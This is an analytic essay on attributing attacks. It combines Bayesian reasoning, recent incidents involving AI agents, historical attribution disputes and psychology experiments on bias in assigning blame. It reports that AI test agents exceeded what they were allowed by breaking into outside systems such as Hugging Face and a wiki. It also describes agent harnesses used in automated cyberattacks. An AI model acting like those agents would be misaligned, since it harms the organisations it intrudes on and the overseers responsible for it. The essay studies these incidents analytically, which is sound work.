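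An outsider can still learn something from the conclusion by treating Anthropic as a fallible witness. Suppose she thinks Anthropic would announce a state sponsor in 90 per cent of cases where there was one and 15 per cent of cases where there wasn't. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 6, so if she began with even odds, she should now be about 86 per cent sure that there was a state sponsor. "High confidence" refers to the basis for the judgement, which outsiders can't see, so she shouldn't read it as a probability of 95 per cent or more.

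The three OpenAI cases ended in admissions, but this one probably won't, because the group and its presumed sponsor could settle the matter but have no reason to. The link with the Chinese state will stay a judgement unless another government or a defector produces evidence.

### Cases from the autumn of 2026

Newer cases look more like GTG-1002 than Hugging Face, but the builder is often unclear too. On 16 November, Google announced an attack that its analysts believe is the first by hackers in which AI handled every stage without a person. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google named no group or state. Google based the description "Russian-speaking" on comments in the code, including a note in a settings file telling the user where to enter access keys.

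A note like that is slightly better evidence than a stray Russian word, because its writer expected someone to read and use it. It still doesn't reveal the writer's nationality or employer. It also identifies the tool's intended users, who may not be the people who used it in this attack. And a forger can get Russian comments from any language model in seconds. Google was right to stop where it did, and even "Russian-speaking hackers" goes a little further than the comments support. The system combined leading commercial models with others that ran on the attackers' own machines, so the AI had several builders.

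Investigators found the same tool, ARTEX, in another group of cases. It is an open-source harness for security testing that appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* summarises several companies' findings about its use. Microsoft reported that a state-aligned group had used it against hundreds of organisations. Google found it while helping victims of intrusions. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's decoy systems received requests from agents using ARTEX in several campaigns, one of which targeted cryptocurrency exchanges.

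An analyst who finds ARTEX in a new attack shouldn't blame the state-aligned group that Microsoft reported on that evidence alone, for the same reason that the hospital's analyst had to drop her suspicion of the state once the intruder's tools were public. The largest campaign that Amazon observed also makes the host's logs less reliable as evidence of who was responsible. Its operators stole credentials for AI services and used the stolen access to hunt for more. In such an attack, the host's log is genuine and matches the victim's records perfectly, but the account it leads to belongs to another victim.

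*BOSSAI*, a 4 November report by the security firm Acronis, describes a system of twelve agents that attacked organisations in eleven countries, including Taiwan's emergency services, and concludes that one operator was behind it. A target is a good clue to motive only if the attacker chose it for a reason, and someone who tries organisations in eleven countries is likely to hit a few that are politically sensitive. The full list of targets is therefore better evidence than the attack on Taiwan alone, which will make many readers think of China.

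### How long attribution took

The delays below start at the first known activity, with two exceptions. The RubyGems delay starts at the main wave of packages, six days after the first one, and the GTG-1002 delay starts when Anthropic noticed the group. Both delays would be longer if counted from the first activity.

| Case | Start | First public report | Public attribution | Delay | How firmly settled |
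|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Mid-September 2025 (detected) | November 2025 | November 2025 | About 2 months | Builder certain; link with the Chinese state is Anthropic's judgement |
| RubyGems | 11 May 2026 (main wave) | 12 May | 11 September | 123 days | OpenAI confirmed; success of the key theft unknown |
| DseWiki | 24 May 2026 | 4 September | 4 September | 103 days | OpenAI confirmed by 7 September |
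| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 16 July | 21 July | 10 days | OpenAI admitted it; the victim's evidence matched |
| Google's automated attack | No date given | 16 November 2026 | None beyond "Russian-speaking" | Open | Operator unnamed |

The Hugging Face attack was the most serious of OpenAI's three cases, which partly explains the speed. Luck also helped, because OpenAI was a customer and its staff found credentials that they needed to report to their owner. Without that contact, the two companies could have kept investigating the same attack separately. The RubyGems maintainers and the DseWiki moderator had nobody to share findings with, and each reasonably assumed the agents were an ordinary nuisance and cleaned up.

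The time it takes for a source to become public is also a poor measure of how long it was in doubt. OpenAI had apparently settled the question internally for DseWiki by late June. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, pointed out in a letter to the company that it had acknowledged activity going back to May in a footnote to its reply to his earlier questions.

### Why solved cases mislead

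The cases with a firm answer are three laboratory accidents, all at OpenAI, and perhaps one state operation. These counts do not show that a new attack by an AI agent is three times as likely to be a runaway test as the work of a state, because how often a case is solved depends on who was responsible. Companies sometimes confess, but states almost never do, and criminals have to be caught.

In an invented example, 30 of 100 attacks by AI agents are laboratory accidents, 20 are state operations and 50 are crimes. The public eventually learns the truth about 60 per cent of the accidents, 10 per cent of the state operations and 20 per cent of the crimes.

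| | All attacks | Solved | Share of solved | Unsolved | Share of unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 30 | 18 | 60% | 12 | 17% |
| State operations | 20 | 2 | 7% | 18 | 26% |
| Crimes | 50 | 10 | 33% | 40 | 57% |

Accidents make up 30 per cent of the attacks but 60 per cent of the solved ones. If the analyst uses 60 per cent as her prior and then finds a clue that favours an accident by 6 to 1, she ends at 90 per cent, when the correct prior of 30 per cent would have given 72. She can correct the count by dividing the number of solved cases of each kind by the share of that kind that gets solved. Those shares are guesses, so she should try several values.

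The bias may even run the other way, because companies don't disclose every incident. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack after the victim had gone public, and confirmed the other two cases after outsiders had published the evidence. According to SiliconANGLE, the company explained the difference by saying that it handled Hugging Face as a security breach, which has an established disclosure procedure, but regarded the wiki as another example of a kind of misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) that it had already described in its research. By that reasoning, a company may never announce a runaway test that breaks into nothing important. If the public learned of only 15 per cent of the accidents in the example, accidents would make up 27 per cent of the solved cases, slightly less than their true share.

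Incidents from a single company can also distort the record. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. An analyst who added 100 accidents to her count would find accidents overwhelmingly common, but those incidents came from one company over a short period and partly from the same weaknesses. They are good evidence about OpenAI in 2026, but much weaker evidence of how often other laboratories lose control of a test, and they are not evidence that states attack less than before.

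The same selection distorts likelihoods. Agents signed themselves "oai" in two of the three solved accidents, but this may overstate how often runaway agents name their builder, because those that do are much easier to identify. The volunteers who looked for more cases also searched for names and phrases from DseWiki, so accidents in which agents left no name could still be in the archives as unexplained spam. The gap between known and actual cases is even wider for state operations. Anthropic could see GTG-1002 only because the group used a hosted model instead of running its own.

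The longer an attack goes unsolved, the less likely it is to have been a laboratory accident. In the invented example, the chance falls from 30 per cent at the outset to 17 per cent for an attack that stays unsolved, because laboratories have admitted many of the accidents by then. The estimate should fall slowly, because after four months without a confession, the RubyGems attack would have looked like a probable crime.

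## Older attribution disputes and how they ended

The AI cases of 2025 and 2026 are so recent that few people have had time to test even the accepted answers. Some older disputes about responsibility lasted years or decades. In each of the five below, serious people had evidence for at least two explanations, and often the clue that impressed them most at first did not settle the dispute.

### Solar Sunrise: an attack that fitted the news

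In February 1998, the United States was sending about 2,000 marines to the Persian Gulf because Iraq had shut weapons inspectors out of several sites. In the same weeks, intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified US military computer systems. The National Security Archive (2023), which publishes declassified documents, recounts the investigation, code-named Solar Sunrise. Investigators traced the intruders' route through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. The FBI told its field offices in a memo that the scale and timing of the intrusions had "raised major concerns". John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, called the attack the most organised and systematic the Pentagon had seen.

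Other clues suggested a less capable intruder. The attackers used a weakness in one version of a common operating system, and according to The IT Law Wiki, their tools were only moderately sophisticated. They reached no classified systems. Democracy Now!'s *Hackers Mount Electronic Assault on U.S. Military Computer Systems* (1998) reported that Pentagon officials said they had no evidence of an attempt to disrupt the deployment. So the officials who suspected Iraq did not publicly accuse it.

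Investigators traced the intrusion back using logs from universities and private owners whose machines the intruders had used. After three weeks, the investigators identified two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and an older Israeli teenager, Ehud Tenenbaum, who had guided them. The two Californians pleaded guilty.

The gateway was a weaker clue than it seemed. Investigators saw activity in Germany, France, Israel, the Emirates and Taiwan, and the Pentagon was alarmed by the one stop that fitted the crisis. Suppose, with invented figures, that each foreign stop has a 10 per cent chance of being in a country that looks suspicious that month. Five stops then have a 41 per cent chance of including at least one by coincidence. If Iraqi hackers would have left such a trace 80 per cent of the time, it is only about twice as likely to appear if Iraq was responsible. The timing was not much stronger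 evidence, because the dispute over inspections had been building since October 1997 and an intrusion in any of those months would have seemed well timed.

The attack seemed organised to Hamre largely because of its scale. But a few people with automatic tools can break into hundreds of computers, and the teenagers compromised more than 500. AI agents make scale an even less reliable guide to the size of the organisation behind an attack.

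### Sverdlovsk: dead livestock on a map

In April and May 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, while US agencies blamed a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city.

The Soviet account was credible. Livestock in the region had suffered from anthrax since before the 1917 revolution, and animals had died of it south of the city that spring. Health teams had seized uninspected meat at checkpoints and put up posters warning people about it. In 1988 two of the Soviet doctors who had dealt with the outbreak presented their figures at meetings in the United States: 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin. Several of the scientists who later investigated on site attended those meetings. According to *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin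 and colleagues, 1994), they thought the doctors had made a plausible case but needed more evidence. The health teams' behaviour was weak support for the Soviet account, since they would have acted the same way if their superiors had misled them.

The researchers reached Sverdlovsk in 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they worked from gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families, and a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to pay compensation. Autopsies by Russian pathologists indicated that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. The researchers plotted where 66 patients had probably been in the daytime during the week of 2 April. Sixty of them had probably been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.

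A shop or canteen selling bad meat might also produce a cluster, but that would make two other facts very hard to explain. First, nine of the patients lived and worked outside the affected part of the city, but five of them had attended military reserve classes at an army base inside the strip. Second, on Monday 2 April, the day the classes began, the wind blew along the strip from early morning until evening. It came from that direction in fewer than 2 per cent of the weather reports for the rest of the month. The first people fell ill two days after the classes began.

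The six villages where livestock died all lay on the same line as the strip, up to 50 kilometres from Compound 19. A leak on 2 April would explain why the deaths followed that line, whereas tainted meat could have come from sick animals anywhere in the countryside. The deaths had seemed to support the meat explanation until somebody recorded in more detail where they happened.

The leak still doesn't neatly explain every detail. Documents mention a sheep slaughtered in one village on 28 March, five days before the wind blew toward the village, although the first animal deaths with a documented diagnosis of anthrax date from 5 April. If the March sheep had anthrax, the leak can't have caused it, but a single earlier case would not be surprising in a region where the disease was common. None of the known victims was younger than 24, and Meselson and colleagues could not explain why. Tainted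 meat doesn't explain it either, because children also eat meat.

The map appeared fifteen years after the outbreak, and politicians had partly conceded the point by then. In May 1992 newspapers quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause. His statement was less damaging than an admission by a Soviet leader would have been, because it mainly embarrassed a state that no longer existed. The head of Yeltsin's own disarmament committee later expressed doubt about it. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* notes that officials had defended natural explanations for ten years.

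It identified the place and the day, but not what the staff had been doing. Military officials said the staff had been working on a vaccine, while US agencies suspected a weapons programme. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. If he was right, the release was an accident, even if the work behind it was illegal.

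### The anthrax letters: from a strain to a person

Within a month of the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news offices and two senators. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), 22 people fell ill and five of them died. The timing and the text, which called for death to America and Israel, suggested foreign terrorists, but anyone could have written those words, as with the initials in the hospital case.

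The spores suggested a different source. *Opening Statement by Alice P. Gast* (2008) explains that they belonged to the Ames strain, which is uncommon in nature. Scientists isolated it in 1981 from a dead cow in Texas, and it spread among laboratories after a shipment to USAMRIID, the US Army's institute for infectious diseases. The FBI collected samples of the strain from laboratories around the world, compared them with the spores in the letters, and linked the spores to a flask at USAMRIID labelled RMR-1029.

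The FBI spent years pursuing Steven Hatfill, who had once worked at USAMRIID, before clearing him in 2008. The government paid him a settlement of about $5.8 million. By then the FBI had turned to Bruce Ivins, a USAMRIID microbiologist with access to the flask. He maintained his innocence. CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011) reports that he killed himself in July 2008 as the FBI was preparing charges. Good Morning America called the flask the cornerstone of the case against him.

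The FBI then asked for an independent review of its science. The reviewers confirmed that the spores were of the Ames strain but were less certain of their link to the flask. Their vice chair, David Relman, said in KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011) that the evidence supported a link but did not prove it, and that other sources remained possible. The flask was also not the immediate source, because somebody must have grown new spores from the original material at least once. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) gives the main finding, that the scientific evidence was not enough by itself to show where the spores came from.

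The reviewers judged only the scientific evidence, so their review did not clear Ivins, although some people read it that way. The FBI also relied on ordinary detective work, such as records of Ivins working late and alone in his laboratory shortly before the mailings. Proof that the spores came from the flask would not have been enough to convict him either. If 100 people could have taken material from it, then even with a perfect match, their average chance of being guilty would have been 1 per cent before investigators considered other evidence.

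Tracing the anthrax to the flask didn't identify who used it, just as tracing a fine-tuned AI model to its parent doesn't identify who used the fine-tuned model. The FBI's comparison also covered only the samples that laboratories had supplied, so, like a classifier with a fixed list of models, it couldn't identify a source outside that set. The FBI took almost seven years to name Ivins, and no court ever tested the case.

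### Olympic Destroyer: a record that didn't match its program

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware shut down computers that the organisers depended on. The official website went offline and the stadium's Wi-Fi failed. Security firms called the malware Olympic Destroyer and within weeks had found clues pointing to three countries. Talos, Cisco's research group, noticed that a file-erasing routine resembled one belonging to Lazarus, a hacking group that works for North Korea. The firm Intezer found code fragments that also appeared in Chinese groups' tools. The malware also spread through a network in much the same way as NotPetya, which several governments had just attributed to Russia.

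The most persuasive clue was an obscure part of the program called the Rich header. Microsoft's development tools add this header to the programs they build, recording which tools were used and their versions. Unrelated programs seldom have identical headers, so analysts treat the header like a fingerprint. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, found that the header in the file-erasing component exactly matched the one in a known Lazarus program and no other in its collection.

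Kaspersky's researchers then checked the header against the rest of the program. The header listed tools from the late 1990s, but the program contained material that only a much later version of those tools could have produced. The header was a fake that somebody had copied from a Lazarus program. Kaspersky published this finding in March, about a month after the attack.

Before the check, the match with Lazarus seemed extremely improbable unless Lazarus had written the program. Afterwards, the header was evidence that North Korea was not responsible, because its hackers had little reason to forge their own signature. A double bluff was possible, but nobody had evidence for one. The check exposed the forgery only because the forger had changed one part of the program but failed to change another part that depended on the same fact.

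The forgery didn't show who was responsible, because many security researchers had a copy of the Lazarus program and anyone with a copy could have taken its header. The evidence against Russia came largely from outside the program used in the attack. Michael Matonis of the security firm FireEye studied the infected documents that the attackers had sent before the Games, and used features they shared to trace a network of servers. One of the web addresses he found had also been used in intrusions at US state election boards in 2016. In July 2018 US prosecutors charged an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over an intrusion at a state election board.

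Such a link is much harder to plant than a header, because a forger would have needed to control the right web address in 2016, well before the Olympic attack. Russia also had a motive, since the International Olympic Committee had barred its team from competing under the national flag over doping. In October 2020, two years and eight months after the opening ceremony, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455 with a series of attacks including this one, and Britain blamed the same unit. Russia denies responsibility, and none of the six has stood trial.

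### COVID-19: agencies that share evidence and disagree

Nearly seven years after the first cases in Wuhan, China, nobody has established where the COVID-19 virus came from. The main competing explanations are infection from an animal and a research-related accident, probably at the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

In 2023 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reported that all the US intelligence agencies considered both an animal origin and a laboratory origin for COVID-19 plausible. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought infection from an animal more likely, while the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory incident. ODNI attributed the disagreement largely to how the agencies weighed intelligence reports, scientific publications and the gaps in each.

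In January 2025, the CIA joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in favouring a laboratory origin for COVID. According to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*, it had low confidence in this judgement and no new intelligence. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes a memo from the same month, which the group obtained through a lawsuit. In the memo, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favour an animal origin. Hart, in *The Lab-Leak Memos*, argues for a laboratory origin but reports that the Department of Energy also has low confidence in that conclusion and the FBI has moderate confidence.

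The agencies draw on much of the same material, so their positions are not independent. The CIA's change should shift an outsider's view only slightly, because the CIA had reconsidered old evidence rather than found more. Its low confidence could also mean a probability only slightly above 50 per cent.

A public statement can be much firmer than the assessments behind it. When Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, released declassified COVID-19 records in June 2026, ODNI's accompanying statement, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, treated a laboratory leak as established. But Çebi Demir (2026) noted in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* that the intelligence agencies still had no definitive conclusion. An analyst who wants to know what an agency believes should look for its stated confidence level.

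The agencies know what evidence could change their minds. In a 2023 memo quoted by Hart, the National Intelligence Council says that evidence of a Chinese laboratory holding the virus, or a close relative, would be a significant factor in favour of a laboratory origin. The laboratory under suspicion would have the best records of this, just as an AI company would have the best records of its own test going wrong.

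### Where the Rootclaim calculations diverged

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim to settle public disputes with Bayes' theorem. Rootclaim concluded that the virus that causes COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and Wilf offered to bet 100,000 dollars on its conclusions in a debate before judges both sides agreed on. Peter Miller, a programmer with no background in debating, accepted. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* summarises the 15 hours of argument. Both judges, one trained in microbiology and the other in applied mathematics, decided in favour of an animal origin.

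Each side had published a full calculation using the same theorem and much the same evidence, but their final odds differed by many orders of magnitude. Much of the gap came from how they treated two coincidences. The pandemic began in a city with a large coronavirus laboratory, which would be a coincidence if the virus came from an animal, and doctors found the first known cluster at a market selling wild animals about six miles from the laboratory, which would be a coincidence if the virus had escaped from there.

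Miller thought the second coincidence far less likely. About one Wuhan resident in 10,000 was a vendor at the market, so he put the chance that a leak would first be noticed there at 1 in 10,000. He also estimated the chance at below 1 in 1,600, because the market ranked about 1,600th in the city by phone check-ins. Wilf replied that people seldom check in at fish markets, that this one was crowded and badly ventilated, and that about half of China's later outbreaks had begun at markets, including some with no wild animals. Miller attributed those outbreaks to imported frozen goods carrying the virus.

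They disagreed about whether to compare the market with all the places where people gather, of which there are thousands, or only with the far smaller number where Chinese outbreaks have begun.

Wilf also objected more generally to such small numbers. Even a one-in-a-billion DNA match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because laboratories make errors and people plant evidence. Similarly, Miller's figure is right only if a leak would spread at random through the city. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that leaks tend to surface at markets, and that if they do, one in ten surfaces there. This possibility alone gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, ten times Miller's figure.

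The prior was also in dispute. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten puts the usual estimate of a laboratory's chance of a leak at about 0.2 per cent, and the judges' estimate at about 2 per cent. The table below shows how much these two inputs can change the answer. Its other assumptions are invented: a natural pandemic has a 2 per cent chance of starting in a given year and a 1 per cent chance of starting in Wuhan if it does, natural outbreaks always surface at the market, and every leak causes a pandemic. The table leaves out the genetics of the virus, which took up a whole session of the debate.

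| Chance that a leak would first surface at the market | Probability of animal origin, if the leak rate is 2% | The same, if the leak rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,600 | 94% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 50% |

The arithmetic in every cell is correct, but two numbers that nobody can measure well move the answer from 9 per cent to 99.9. Levin (2025) made a later calculation with four components in *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*. *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, discusses a colleague's question of whether Levin's paper should leave a sensible person very convinced of a leak. The paper by itself shouldn't, unless its conclusion holds for other defensible values of the components.

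Wilf (2024) argues in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results* that he lost because Rootclaim had deliberately avoided extreme factors and Miller had not, so judges who couldn't decide between them ended up with some average that favoured Miller. Averaging can have this effect. Suppose Rootclaim says that one clue favours a leak by 10 to 1 and another is neutral, while Miller says that the first is neutral and the second favours an animal by 10,000 to 1. A judge who takes the geometric mean of their figures gets about 3 to 1 for a leak from the first clue and 100 to 1 for an animal from the second. Together the clues favour an animal by about 32 to 1, even though the judge gave both debaters equal weight.

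This is probably not why Wilf lost the debate. The judges wrote about 40,000 words between them and treated their calculations as a supplement. Eric Stansifer, the mathematician, was not convinced that such a calculation was appropriate. Will van Treuren thought that Bayesian methods made reasoning easier to inspect but no more objective, because people still choose the inputs by intuition. Miller's most extreme odds are also poor evidence of what he believed. Scott Alexander apologised in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, for presenting them as partly serious when Miller had meant them as a joke.

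Some of the disagreement was about facts, which no choice of probabilities can resolve. One early patient, a Mr Chen, had no known connection with the market. He preceded the first confirmed case there if he fell ill on 8 December 2019, but not if he caught the virus in hospital on 16 December, as Miller maintained. Weissman (2026) argues that there are many signs of earlier cases unconnected with the market, and that unless all of them are spurious, the first infections almost certainly happened elsewhere. If he is right, the market loses most of its value as evidence. That wouldn't prove a leak, because an animal could have infected somebody elsewhere.

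A group of experienced forecasters at the Good Judgment Project also studied the question carefully and remained uncertain, putting the probability of an animal origin at 75 per cent. They listed the Rootclaim debate among their most interesting sources, so their estimate is not fully independent of it.

### What the histories leave out

The times below run from the start of each attack or outbreak to the conclusion in the third column.

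| Case | Early suspicion | Later conclusion | Time | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise | Iraq | Three teenagers | About 3 weeks | Little |
| Sverdlovsk | Meat (Soviet officials) or a leak (US agencies) | A leak from Compound 19 | 15 years | What the staff were working on |
| Anthrax letters | Foreign terrorists | Bruce Ivins, according to the FBI | Nearly 7 years | Whether he did it |
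| Olympic Destroyer | North Korea, among others | Russian military intelligence | 2 years 8 months | No trial |
| COVID-19 | An animal at the market | None agreed | Nearly 7 years so far | The source |

These histories are useful because they show how attribution can go wrong. An analyst who knows about the copied header will check whether a clue agrees with the rest of the file, and one who knows about Emirnet will ask how many other countries the route passed through. The histories can also prompt analysts to consider other explanations, such as a bored teenager or an insider.

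Like the solved AI cases, these older cases don't show how often each kind of suspect is guilty. They are famous partly because they had surprising endings. When a government suspects a rival's hackers and soon confirms it, few people write about the case 25 years later. The histories therefore make first suspicions look less reliable than they are. To set a prior for who was behind the February 1998 intrusions, investigators would have needed to know how many of the break-ins at military networks in the 1990s, including the unremarkable ones that never got a code name, were by foreign governments and how many were by amateurs.

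## Experiments on the biases that affect judgements of blame

In 1998 Pentagon officials were following both the crisis over Iraq and their network logs, and nobody can now tell how much each contributed to their suspicion. Psychologists can separate such influences by giving two groups the same evidence, changing one thing about the situation and comparing the verdicts. Most of their experiments ask students or paid online volunteers to judge short invented cases. The results are more reliable evidence that a bias exists than of how large it would be in a real investigation.

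### Taking accidents for intentions

In *It's no accident*, Rosset (2008) tested whether people treat actions as deliberate by default. In the first of three studies, participants read sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which could describe either an accident or a deliberate act, and chose the better interpretation. The half who had to answer quickly judged significantly more of the actions intentional. Rosset proposed that people first interpret an action as intentional, and need time and effort to replace that interpretation.

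Another of the studies used 12 sentences describing actions. Participants who decided whether each action was intentional remembered more of the unintentional ones than participants who rated how pleasant the actions were. Extra effort in judging the accidents would explain this, but the result is less direct evidence of that effort than the timed answers are. Rosset concluded that adults have an implicit bias to infer intention in all behaviour.

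"All" is too broad. *Syntax and intentionality* (Strickland, Fisher and colleagues, 2014) also compared hurried and unhurried answers. Hurried people were more likely to see intention in the grammatical subject of a sentence, as Rosset would predict, but less likely to see it in the object. So the basic effect was found again, but it depends on wording. If it extends to machines, a hurried reader of the headline "AI agents attack company" would lean towards seeing a deliberate attack, partly because the agents are the grammatical subject.

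This bias leads people to judge an accident less likely, and deliberate action by states, criminals or terrorists more likely. Every explanation in Hugging Face's first account involved a hostile attacker, which fits this pattern, although security staff also had years of experience to support that assumption.

### Rivals who seem to act as one

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* that governments see their rivals as more centralised, planned and coordinated than they are. He based this argument on history, not experiments. Officials know about the quarrels, delays and misunderstood orders on their own side, but they see only the results of a rival's decisions. They can therefore mistake the actions of two agencies that never consulted each other for a coordinated plan.

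In Lin's example of the San Francisco intrusion, the head of the crime group dined with a Russian security officer, who only complained about his work. An American analyst who discovered the dinner would be tempted to infer that the officer had ordered the intrusion. The bias makes analysts overestimate the probability of a state operation and underestimate the probability that criminals acted on their own or that a state's own programme had an accident. It could also lead outsiders to assume that OpenAI's inquiry to Hugging Face on 17 July was a cover-up, because they imagine that everyone in the company shares the same knowledge and aims.

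Nobody can calculate an error rate from Jervis's evidence, because a historian who looks for muddles that were mistaken for plans will find some, and cases in which a rival really was acting to a plan attract less attention. The campaign described in Mandiant's report on Unit 61398, for example, was about as organised as it looked. Still, Jervis's argument gives analysts a good reason to ask for evidence that someone gave an order before they assume it.

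### Searching for what fits

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increased. Many students guessed something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two, and then proposed only sets that fitted their guess. They heard "yes" every time and grew more confident. Proposing 1, 2 and 3 would have exposed the mistake. Only six students gave the correct rule at their first attempt. Later researchers have found the same difficulty many times.

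Looking for evidence that a hypothesis predicts is often sensible, but it fails when the same evidence would also turn up under a rival hypothesis, as with the hospital intruder's tools once they were public. Searching only for evidence that fits favours whichever suspect was considered first. It can strengthen the case for an accident as easily as the case for a state, particularly when volunteers are searching the web for more traces of a company that has already confessed.

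Research on computer attacks has rarely examined such habits. Gomez (2019), in *Sound the alarm! Updating beliefs and degradative cyber operations*, points out that most studies explain the behaviour of states by their large-scale attributes. These studies leave out individual decision-makers, so they can't explain why states fail to take in information they already have.

### The first account after its correction

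Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published the best-known experiments on how people respond to corrected accounts in 1994. Participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message reported that a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Participants then answered questions about the fire, such as what might have caused the explosions. Many still relied on the paint and gas in their answers, including people who remembered the correction.

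One explanation is that people build a causal story as they read, and a correction that offers no other cause leaves that story incomplete. In another experiment, Johnson and Seifert gave some participants a replacement cause, evidence of arson, and these participants relied less on the paint and gas. In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 later studies and found that corrected misinformation still had a small influence on average.

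The direction depends on who gets blamed early, which in fast-moving cases is often a state already in the news. Clearing a suspect without naming another leaves the kind of gap in the explanation that Johnson and Seifert described. Kaspersky did this in March 2018, when it showed that somebody had forged the North Korean signature in Olympic Destroyer but could not show who. It may be especially hard to replace an attack with an accident as the explanation, because at first the accident often has no named cause beyond "something went wrong".

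### Striking clues and detailed stories

Some biases lead people to miscalculate probabilities. In 1978 three researchers at Harvard asked 60 doctors and medical students about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy people. They asked how likely a person with a positive result is to have the disease. Among 1,000 people there will be about one true positive and 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2 per cent. Only 11 of the 60 got it right, and the most common answer was 95 per cent. When another team repeated the question at a Boston hospital in 2014, 14 of 61 people answered correctly.

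Those who answered 95 per cent ignored the base rate, the share of people who have the disease before anyone takes a test. They also confused the probability of the clue with the probability of the hypothesis. An analyst would make the same mistake if software with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate matched some code to a terrorist group and she concluded that the group was 95 per cent likely to be responsible. Analysts who neglect base rates are too quick to blame rare culprits with distinctive signatures, usually terrorists or a particular foreign unit, and too slow to blame ordinary criminals. They would also be too quick to blame a laboratory accident if accidents are rare and the clue is a laboratory's initials.

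Detail can distort a judgement in a similar way. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment they had run on professional forecasters at a conference in the summer of 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this suspension would follow. The second event can't be more probable than the first, because every case of it is also a case of the first. But the second group's average estimate was 0.47 per cent, while the first group's was only 0.14 per cent.

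The invasion gave a reason for the break in relations, and people seem to judge a story by how coherent it is. This error, the conjunction fallacy, is among the easiest in psychology to reproduce, though far fewer people make it when the question asks how many cases out of 100 fit each description.

Most readers would find "a state stole the model from a laboratory and attacked the hospital in revenge for sanctions" more convincing than "a state was behind the attack", because it includes a motive and a method, but it must be less probable. The effect favours hypotheses that make good stories, as state operations usually do. Accidents tend to make weaker stories because they often begin with something mundane, such as a badly configured server. However, the Hugging Face attack, in which agents broke into another company because of a test, is a good enough story to benefit from the same bias.

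### Anger, party and employer

People also have reasons to want a particular answer. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways*, had 402 American adults read about a fictional bombing with hundreds of casualties. In the story, intelligence agencies and the media suspected an invented group called the Sons of Freedom. The experiment randomly varied whether the target was the participants' own country or a foreign one, and whether the group had claimed the attack.

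When nobody had claimed the attack, 51 per cent of participants whose own country was the target were at least somewhat confident that the Sons of Freedom were responsible, compared with 34 per cent of those reading about a foreign country. When there was a claim of responsibility, the two groups did not differ significantly. Participants whose own country was the target were also more likely to choose "anger" as the best word for how they felt (33 per cent against 20 per cent). In a statistical analysis, anger accounted for about a quarter of the gap in confidence.

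With about 100 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percentage points, and this is only one experiment. It shows that a victim and a bystander can draw different conclusions from identical evidence, but not that the angrier group was wrong, since the story did point to the Sons of Freedom. Pischedda and colleagues see the same divergence in 2007, when Estonia's leaders blamed Russia for a wave of cyberattacks while officials of other NATO members, who probably had much of the same intelligence, held back. Angry people look for a plausible culprit, so they are more inclined to blame states and groups that have made threats than to conclude that the cause was an accident, where there is nobody obvious to hate.

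*Cyberattacks and public opinion* reports that people who are uncertain about a cyberattack fall back on what they already think of the suspected country, giving allies more benefit of the doubt than rivals. Ryan Shandler, who worked on the study, said in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) that people faced with the unknown imagine "one bad guy in his mom's basement" taking over the world. So people don't always assume a foreign government is responsible, and fear can also make them exaggerate what a lone criminal could do.

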